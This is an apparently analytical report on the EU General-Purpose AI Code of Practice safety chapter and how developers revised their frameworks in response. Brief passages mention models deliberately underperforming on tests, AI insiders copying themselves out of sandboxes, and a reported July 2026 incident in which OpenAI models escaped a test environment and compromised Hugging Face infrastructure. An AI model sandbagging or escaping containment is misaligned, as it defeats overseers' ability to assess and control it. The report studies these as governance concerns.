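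Under Measure 1.2, signatories "will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". They must carry out a full risk assessment before each model's release, and again if something later undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe enough. They must also review the Framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if they have reason to think that it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. In the review, they must record each departure from the Framework and the reason for it. If more departures are likely, signatories must also plan how to prevent them.

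### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

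Henry Papadatos, who had commented on drafts of the Code, wrote in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks when the Code came out. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chairs listed examples it must draw on, including discrimination, damage to the environment, threats to privacy and the concentration of power. But the company can set a risk aside if it concludes that the risk doesn't meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, so it can't leave a subject out without the office noticing.

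*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this outcome a compromise. It notes that the four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and that fundamental rights appear only to a limited extent, under manipulation. This is a fair description of the compulsory list. Whether the wider search for risks makes up for the limited coverage of rights depends on how strictly the AI Office assesses a company's reasons for excluding a risk.

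For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers outside evidence, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then works out the steps by which the model could cause the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Papadatos considers these last two tasks a major advance, because companies had mostly just compared test scores with capability thresholds. He may be too optimistic about the estimates, since the Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", which a company could give without much analysis.

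Under the Code, testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

### When a company needs outside evaluators

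Independent outsiders must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions.

A company can do without independent external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before July 2025. The company must also know the reference model in detail, so it will usually be one of its own. Accepting any older model as a possible reference is generous, because nobody had to assess those models under the Code, though they qualify only if there is no other reason to think their risks unacceptable.

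The other exception covers a company that has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. This leaves some doubt about whether a small testing firm that gets much of its income from one developer would qualify. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission's report on the workshop, published in October, records that participants wanted the criteria for financial and management independence clarified. It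 adds that the Commission's views may still change.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe. They also get access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

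### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1, the chapter's central rule, requires a company to define risk tiers, explain how it will use them, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though a company may add other factors, such as how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Tiers are mandatory for the four compulsory risks, but a company may use different criteria for any other risk that tiers don't suit.

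A company could define a tier for biological weapons by the share of laboratory planning tasks that a person with basic training can complete with the model's help. The Code doesn't set that share or specify which tier is too dangerous.

When the company compares its results with its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for model abilities that the tests missed, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get round. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code gives no figure. The company must judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, because several risks that look acceptable individually may not be acceptable together.

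Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must withhold the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Before going further, it must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, but Measure 4.2 contains no such exception.

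### Safety and security measures

Safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour must withstand deliberate attack, such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. The Code gives examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory, including filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and releasing it first to vetted users.

The security rules are more prescriptive. A company must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to keep out. These must at least include insiders and non-state groups, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Insiders can be AI models as well as employees, so one required measure is to isolate models in "sandboxes" that they can't copy themselves out of. Others are a register of every device that holds the weights,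 strong encryption, background checks and multi-factor authentication. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it has to explain this to the AI Office.

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Model Report

The Framework covers the company's general approach, while the Model Report covers one model, or several closely related ones. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

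The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection matters because a company could otherwise pick the most reassuring samples. The company must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none. The report also describes in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

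The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any material change the model makes to the wider risks.

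A company must update the report within a reasonable time if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident. If the cause is a change the company made to the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing that change. It must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is similarly safe, or will be replaced by a more capable one within a month.

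### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risk, managing it day to day, supporting and monitoring that management, and independently checking that it is adequate. A company can assign the jobs to suit its structure.

Measure 8.1 also describes an arrangement that, if carried out appropriately, creates a presumption that the company has fulfilled the measure, though not the Act itself. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and may not also run research or products. An internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the system works.

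The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest" even though the chairs had already described one complete way of meeting it. The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of the measures, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. The checklist consists of recommendations, so it adds no duties, but a company that departs from it now has something specific to explain.

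The commitment's other two measures call for adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and for a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and a company that doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. The Code presents non-retaliation as an example of such a sign, which is weaker than a direct promise, though EU whistleblower law applies separately.

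### Incident reports and published summaries

The Code sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five. It must report a death within ten days, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, within fifteen. The duty applies even if the company only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

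The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. A root cause analysis can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then has 60 days to submit a final report. In November 2025 the Commission issued a reporting form whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

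These deadlines all depend on a recognised kind of harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm. Under the Code, such "near misses" can oblige a company to revise its Framework or Model Report, but the AI Office might then learn of a dangerous tendency weeks later than it would learn of a broken server.

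Papadatos notes that the Code doesn't cover a model trained and used only for internal research, even though such a model could be a significant source of loss-of-control risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW reports that OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

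The public gets much less than the AI Office. A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It needn't publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe. Papadatos welcomed the summaries as a significant improvement, since some companies had published no framework at all. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the conditions greatly reduce public scrutiny. The wording supports CSET, because a company can argue that publication would reduce no risk when the AI Office already has the full documents.

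### An invented model, from notification to first incident

Dogwood, an invented company, is about to release its first model with systemic risk. The table shows its main dates under the Code.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Dogwood learns that its training run will exceed 10^25 operations | Notification due within two weeks |
| 25 January | It notifies the Commission | Framework due within four weeks, and two weeks before release |
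| 22 February | It confirms its Framework | AI Office access due within five business days |
| 1 March | The AI Office gets the unredacted Framework | |
| 5–30 April | Outside evaluators test the model | At least 20 business days suggested |
| 1 June | Dogwood releases the model and submits its Model Report | With an interim report on 1 June, the full one could follow by 22 June |
| 8 September | Dogwood learns that criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network | Initial report due within five days |
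| 13 September | It sends the initial report | Update due within four weeks |
| 11 October | It sends an update | |
| 29 October | It resolves the incident | Final report due within 60 days |
| 1 December | Latest date for an updated Model Report | Six months after release, for its most capable model |
| 28 December | Latest date for the final incident report | |
| 1 June 2028 | Latest date for reviewing the Framework | 12 months after release |

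Under Dogwood's Framework, a model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks if it completes half of a set of simulated break-ins. Dogwood has chosen a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats any score of 40% or more as reaching the tier. In April the model scores 43%. For this tier, the Framework requires monitoring of users' requests, and identity checks for anyone who wants help with security testing. Dogwood adds both, has experts attack them, and repeats the assessment. It finds the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model.

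If Dogwood had chosen a margin of five points, the same score would have left the model below the tier, and the Framework would not have required the extra safeguards. The Code permits either margin if Dogwood can show that its choice is appropriate.

The September break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so Dogwood has five days to report it. Had it caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline would have been 10 September. Dogwood's case for release relied partly on the identity checks, and the criminals got round them, so Dogwood must also revise the Model Report within a reasonable time and can't wait until December. If the break-in shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, Dogwood has to restrict or withdraw the model while it fixes the problem.

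### What came from developers and what the Code added

The main ideas in a Safety and Security Framework, capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, came from developers. The Code's additions mostly concern how a company deals with the authorities and uses its own framework.

| Element | First developer frameworks | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Capability levels or risk ratings, which the company chose | Measurable risk tiers, which the company chooses and must justify |
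| Safeguards | Tied to capability | Tied to risk tiers |
| Tests during development | At set increases in effective compute | At trigger points the company chooses and must justify |
| Stopping | Conditions for a pause, or a pause as one option | No development, release or use unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Reports to an authority | None promised | Unredacted Framework and Model Reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
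| Keeping to the document | A public promise | A commitment under the Code, with a review of departures at least every year |
| Changing the document | The company's own procedure | A version number, a record of what changed and why, and access for the AI Office |

The duty to follow the Framework is probably the most important addition. A signatory that misses a promised test has now departed from the Code, and the AI Office can ask why, whereas before, the company might have had to explain itself to journalists. However, the company conducts the yearly review itself. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office receives the Framework and its updates, but the measure doesn't mention the review, so officials may have to request it to find out about departures.

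A company can amend its Framework without permission. It can raise a threshold, confirm the new version under its own procedures and tell the AI Office up to five business days later. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter, since the company promised to publish any change before applying it. A company could therefore adjust its tolerance for risk just before a release by updating its Framework, although CSET says that thresholds defined in advance prevent this. The company would have to record its reasons, and the new threshold would have to meet the same requirement of acceptable risk. A change shortly before a release would look bad in that record, which should deter some companies.

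### Where the guidance is thin

Paul, Weiss noted in 2025 that the final text had lost detail on what companies should put in their frameworks and relied more on general principles. The firm thought the Commission might be hoping that the market would reach a consensus. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which examines more than 40 regulatory documents, makes a similar criticism. It finds detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessment but too little practical guidance on carrying it out. The paper's own summary illustrates the problem, because it treats trigger points as fixed computing thresholds, when a company can choose almost any suitable moment for a test.

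The criticism applies to some parts of the chapter much more than others. A security engineer could start work from the appendix on protecting weights, and the five-day period is clear. The chapter gives much less help to a manager who has to set an "appropriate" safety margin. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which rules out measures taken only for show but doesn't give a method or a number.

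One argument for leaving testing methods open is that they change quickly, and a detailed procedure from July 2025 might have locked companies into poor tests. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* praised the chapter for focusing on outcomes, which leaves room for innovation. The Code also lets a company use a different method if it can show equal or better results.

Officials have since filled in some of the detail. Besides the incident form, the work on evaluators and the study of Commitment 8, signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code coherently (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). None of these measures yet specifies what level of safety is sufficient.

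### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The chapter's main weakness is that signatories set the criteria by which they judge their own models. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker can't choose a more lenient figure, as an AI developer can under the Code. But Papadatos accepts that regulators can't yet set such figures for every AI risk.

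Unlike a developer with a voluntary policy, a signatory to the code does not make the final decision on whether its own risk criteria are adequate. It must explain to the AI Office why those criteria keep the risk acceptable and support the explanation with test results. If the explanation is poor, the Commission can investigate whether the company has met its duties under Article 55, whatever the terms of its Framework.

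But the AI Office needs some basis for rejecting an explanation. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Code requires a justification without defining what makes one adequate, and that companies can present value judgements as technical methods. Its best example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because a refusal can hide an ability, an approach that errs on the side of overstating the danger. The Code tells companies to guard against refusals that make a model look less capable, but leaves the method to them. Two companies could therefore report scores that look comparable but mean different things.

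An October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds the same difficulty in one of the four compulsory risks. Companies' biological evaluations use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't readily compare them. The Office also has limited information on how companies respond to worrying results.

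The duty to justify criteria is therefore likely to work best against extreme cases. If a company's tiers allowed it to release, without safeguards, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the AI Office could reject those tiers even without a common standard. Choosing between two well-argued thresholds that differ moderately, or telling Dogwood that its margin should be fifteen points and not ten, would be much harder. Assessing such arguments also requires specialist staff. The chairs warned in July 2025 that the AI Office had exceptional people but too few of them, constantly working to urgent deadlines, and they too supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100.

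Critics have proposed ways to narrow companies' discretion without fixing every threshold in law. GovAI wants companies to link each capability threshold to a named response and to report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, so that each company has to state its choices and officials can spot outliers. Either proposal could be adopted when the Code is revised, and the chairs suggested reviewing it about every two years.

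## Who signed, and how developers rewrote their frameworks, July 2025 to July 2026

Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Over the following year, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a legal compliance document alongside their existing safety policy. The companies kept control of their voluntary policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause development from its own.

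### Signatures and refusals

OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* (July 2025) that it would sign the Code if the AI Board approved the existing text in its adequacy assessment. The AI Office and the Board met that condition on 1 August, when they found the Code adequate. Mistral had also committed to signing by 22 July, when MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Anthropic would sign too.

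Anthropic said in its announcement that the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". That is broadly true, and having the policy made signing easier for Anthropic than for a company without one. Anthropic also asked for flexibility, citing a change it had made two months earlier to the list of attackers its security had to stop.

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups that had lobbied against rules for foundation models in 2023, also signed. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many don't need a Safety and Security Framework, because they don't train models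 large enough to pose systemic risk. The list includes no major Chinese developer.

The Commission names xAI separately because the company signed only the safety chapter, the longest and most demanding of the three, and must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. When xAI announced this on 31 July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but thought the copyright rules overreached and other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Its choice fits what lobbyists had said during the drafting, when industry fought harder over copyright than over safety frameworks.

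Meta refused the whole Code, citing legal uncertainties, as PPC Land reported, and measures that went beyond the Act. The first reason is harder to understand than the second, because refusing probably increased Meta's uncertainty. Meta still had the same duties under Article 55 but lacked the one text that the Commission had accepted as a way to meet them. However, it avoided written commitments that the Commission could check.

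Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that Meta issued version 1.1 of its own safety framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out, so Meta did not object to safety frameworks in general.

### The year without fines

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the year before enforcement as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to reach the required standard.

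The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and "more legal certainty and trust" than it offered companies that proved compliance in other ways. In its published answers to questions about the Code, it also promised that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply fully, especially in the first year.

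In 2025, a company could sign the Code before it had a Framework that met it. This made signing easy, but it also made the signatory list a poor guide to what companies were doing. Outsiders could see only what each company chose to publish or thought the Code required it to publish.

### Public policies and compliance documents

The table shows seven developers' public policies and how each company's EU duties relate to them. For xAI and Meta, it uses the versions that the Future of Life Institute compared in November 2025.

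| Company | Public safety policy | Document for EU purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025, for California's law and "other regulatory requirements" |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | A Safety and Security Framework, with a public summary of May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Google owes the AI Office a Framework, which it need not publish in full |
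| Microsoft | Has a published policy | As for Google, for any model with systemic risk |
| Mistral | Not among the twelve companies with published policies in December 2025 | As for Google, for any model with systemic risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | As for Google, for any model with systemic risk |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | None under the Code; Meta must show compliance by other adequate means |

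METR's count of twelve companies includes Microsoft but not Mistral. Mistral's position is unusual because it had not joined the voluntary movement but has now promised the AI Office a Framework for any model that poses systemic risk. If the Code prompted entirely new behaviour at any company, it would be at one like Mistral, but this is also where outsiders have the least evidence.

OpenAI's division of work between two documents is the easiest to follow. Its Preparedness Framework dates from three months before the Code was finished. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework would remain "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond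 what the law requires.

Anthropic describes the same arrangement in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but the company will use separate documents where the law requires more or something different.

Google DeepMind has kept developing one public framework. Version 3.1 begins with a reference to risks from "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for what puts a model in the top tier. In the September 2025 version, the company had already introduced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the Code makes the same kind of determination a condition of releasing a model. These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that the company wrote with the EU rules in mind.

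### Where the Code left a mark

The best evidence that the Code changed company frameworks concerns manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it listed four risks in its new compliance document, all of them from the Code, including harmful manipulation. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 it described the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind had added a capability level for manipulation in September 2025, but linked the addition to its own research.

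California's law is unlikely to have caused these additions, because it covers catastrophes defined largely by deaths and property damage, and swaying an election fits that definition badly. The Code is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's change and a likely one for Anthropic's.

The additions are still thin. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It publishes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring a model in use deals with influence campaigns better than testing it beforehand. That may well be right, since a campaign depends on how many accounts and messages someone controls as well as on how persuasive the model is. Even so, the Code requires tiers for all four risks. The unpublished Framework may contain tiers for manipulation, and if it doesn't, OpenAI will have to explain the omission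 to the AI Office.

Changes to security standards are weaker evidence of the Code's influence. The Code requires signatories to protect their models at least against insiders and capable non-state groups. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This closely matches the Code's requirement, but the analysis doesn't attribute the change to the Code. It describes the update as an improvement overall but criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on the company's internal judgement.

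Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before the Code came out. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop, whereas it had previously expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic later cited this change as an example of flexibility. A Framework that copied the exclusion might not meet the Code's minimum, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep its legal document separate.

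### Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

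Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had a motive to find that it hadn't. Williams and Freund take this argument seriously in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

They also point out that the pause commitment had never been absolute. The second version, from October 2024, widened the original exception for extreme emergencies to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection.

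The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only an industry-wide recommendation. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it says "are not hard commitments".

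Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

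Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections. In that case, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing.

The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They came to think that it was better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that the company would not honour, and they valued the new reports. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

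Their defence is persuasive on honesty, but it does less to show that the public is safer. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while publishing a Risk Report that finds a high risk and justifies the release may not. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the research threshold and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

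### What the Code permits when a signatory weakens its policy

The Code did not stop Anthropic from rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. A signatory promises to follow its Safety and Security Framework, and Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in documents separate from the policy. A company that does this can drop a promise from its voluntary policy without having to amend its Framework or record and explain the change for the AI Office.

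A company that weakens its Framework must give the AI Office the new version and explain the change, and the new version must still keep systemic risk acceptable.

Anthropic also remains bound by Measure 4.2 of the Code, which resembles the rule it dropped and allows a developer to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. On paper, this is now stricter than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lets the company proceed when risk across the industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. To do so, Anthropic needs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report.

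Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon despite its safeguards, and a rival had already released a model just as dangerous. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic could argue that the extra risk was small and the benefits justified it. Measure 4.2 has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could try to build one into its Framework by defining acceptable risk in relation to models already available, but it would have to convince the AI Office that this definition kept the risk acceptable. The argument has some force, because withholding a second model achieves less once the first is out. But if the AI Office accepted it, every developer could cite the least careful developer's models to justify releasing its own.

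So the Code has preserved part of the pause commitment, in a document that Anthropic can't abandon without giving up its chosen way of showing compliance. How much remains depends on the level of risk Anthropic defines as acceptable, and on whether the AI Office challenges that definition.

In December 2025 Anthropic praised California's law for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grew. Two months later it openly abandoned a different kind of commitment because of competition. Laws that require companies to publish or file their policies make such changes visible but don't prevent them.

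### OpenAI's account of how it complies

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI described in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) how its work fitted the Code. It presented compliance as a continuation of what it already did: testing models before release, publishing "system cards" with the results, and bringing in outside experts to attack its models. It said its two frameworks together turned principles into decisions about risk assessment, safeguards, reporting and incidents. It also called for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

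The account is general and doesn't go through the Code's commitments one by one or mention any that OpenAI found hard to meet. The Frontier Governance Framework is more useful because a reader can compare it with the Code.

Much of OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider responsible in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least every 12 months and write a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the framework. It will consider updating the Model Reports for its most capable models every six months, with exceptions taken directly from the Code. OpenAI goes slightly further than the Code by promising to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

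The language on outside evaluation is looser. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, while the Code requires independent evaluation, with two exceptions. A reader who had only the public summary would think outside evaluation was optional, though OpenAI may well meet the Code's requirement in practice, and a summary need not contain every detail.

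OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also shows the influence of two legal systems. It includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that match California's law and have no counterpart in the AI Act. OpenAI's wording ("includes") allows for other harms, but the four risks it lists leave out large-scale discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, which the Code requires signatories at least to consider.

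### A rating of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025 against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitments of all twelve would have scored 54%.

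| Area | Best available from any company | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest for governance, even though companies could borrow established practices from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not explain how it had set the thresholds in its policy at the time, and that it shared its list of the most worrying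 weapons capabilities only with selected organisations.

The Code addresses all these subjects, so the ratings indicate where full compliance would change company practice most.

The ratings by Stelling and colleagues can't show whether the Code has changed anything, because they cover each company's public framework at only one point in time, a few months after the Code's duties began. They also leave out the documents that signatories give the AI Office. A company could have written an excellent Framework for the AI Office without changing its public policy, and its score would have stayed the same.

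Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't help much either, because the highest and lowest scorers both signed the Code. Cohere may not have a model that the safety chapter covers.

The scores have other limits, some of them acknowledged in the study. Scoring involves judgement, a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and scores depend more on having a commitment than on its quality. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by the same organisation, SaferAI, so a low score means a framework differs from SaferAI's idea of good risk management. That idea is well grounded in other industries, but nobody has shown that a company scoring 50% is safer than one scoring 25%.

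The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic gave reasons for its 2026 rewrite, but people still disagree about whether it was a retreat.

### Seoul, California and other causes

Most of these policies exist because of the Seoul commitments of May 2024. According to METR, four more companies have since joined the original sixteen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Some, including OpenAI, did so before the Code was finished.

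The Seoul commitments explain the later rewrites less well, and they did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. In July 2026, five months after dropping it, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments, which include a similar promise, among those it was working towards.

California's SB 53 is the strongest alternative to the Code as an explanation for the compliance documents. Since 1 January 2026, it has required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, includes a similar requirement and also requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

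Anthropic published its compliance framework days before California's SB 53 took effect and named that law as the reason. By then, the Code's duties had applied for almost five months. OpenAI published its equivalent nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the Commission could impose fines, so its timing fits the EU's calendar better.

Unlike the Code, SB 53 always requires publication. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. A Californian regulator can therefore hold a company to its own framework more directly, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

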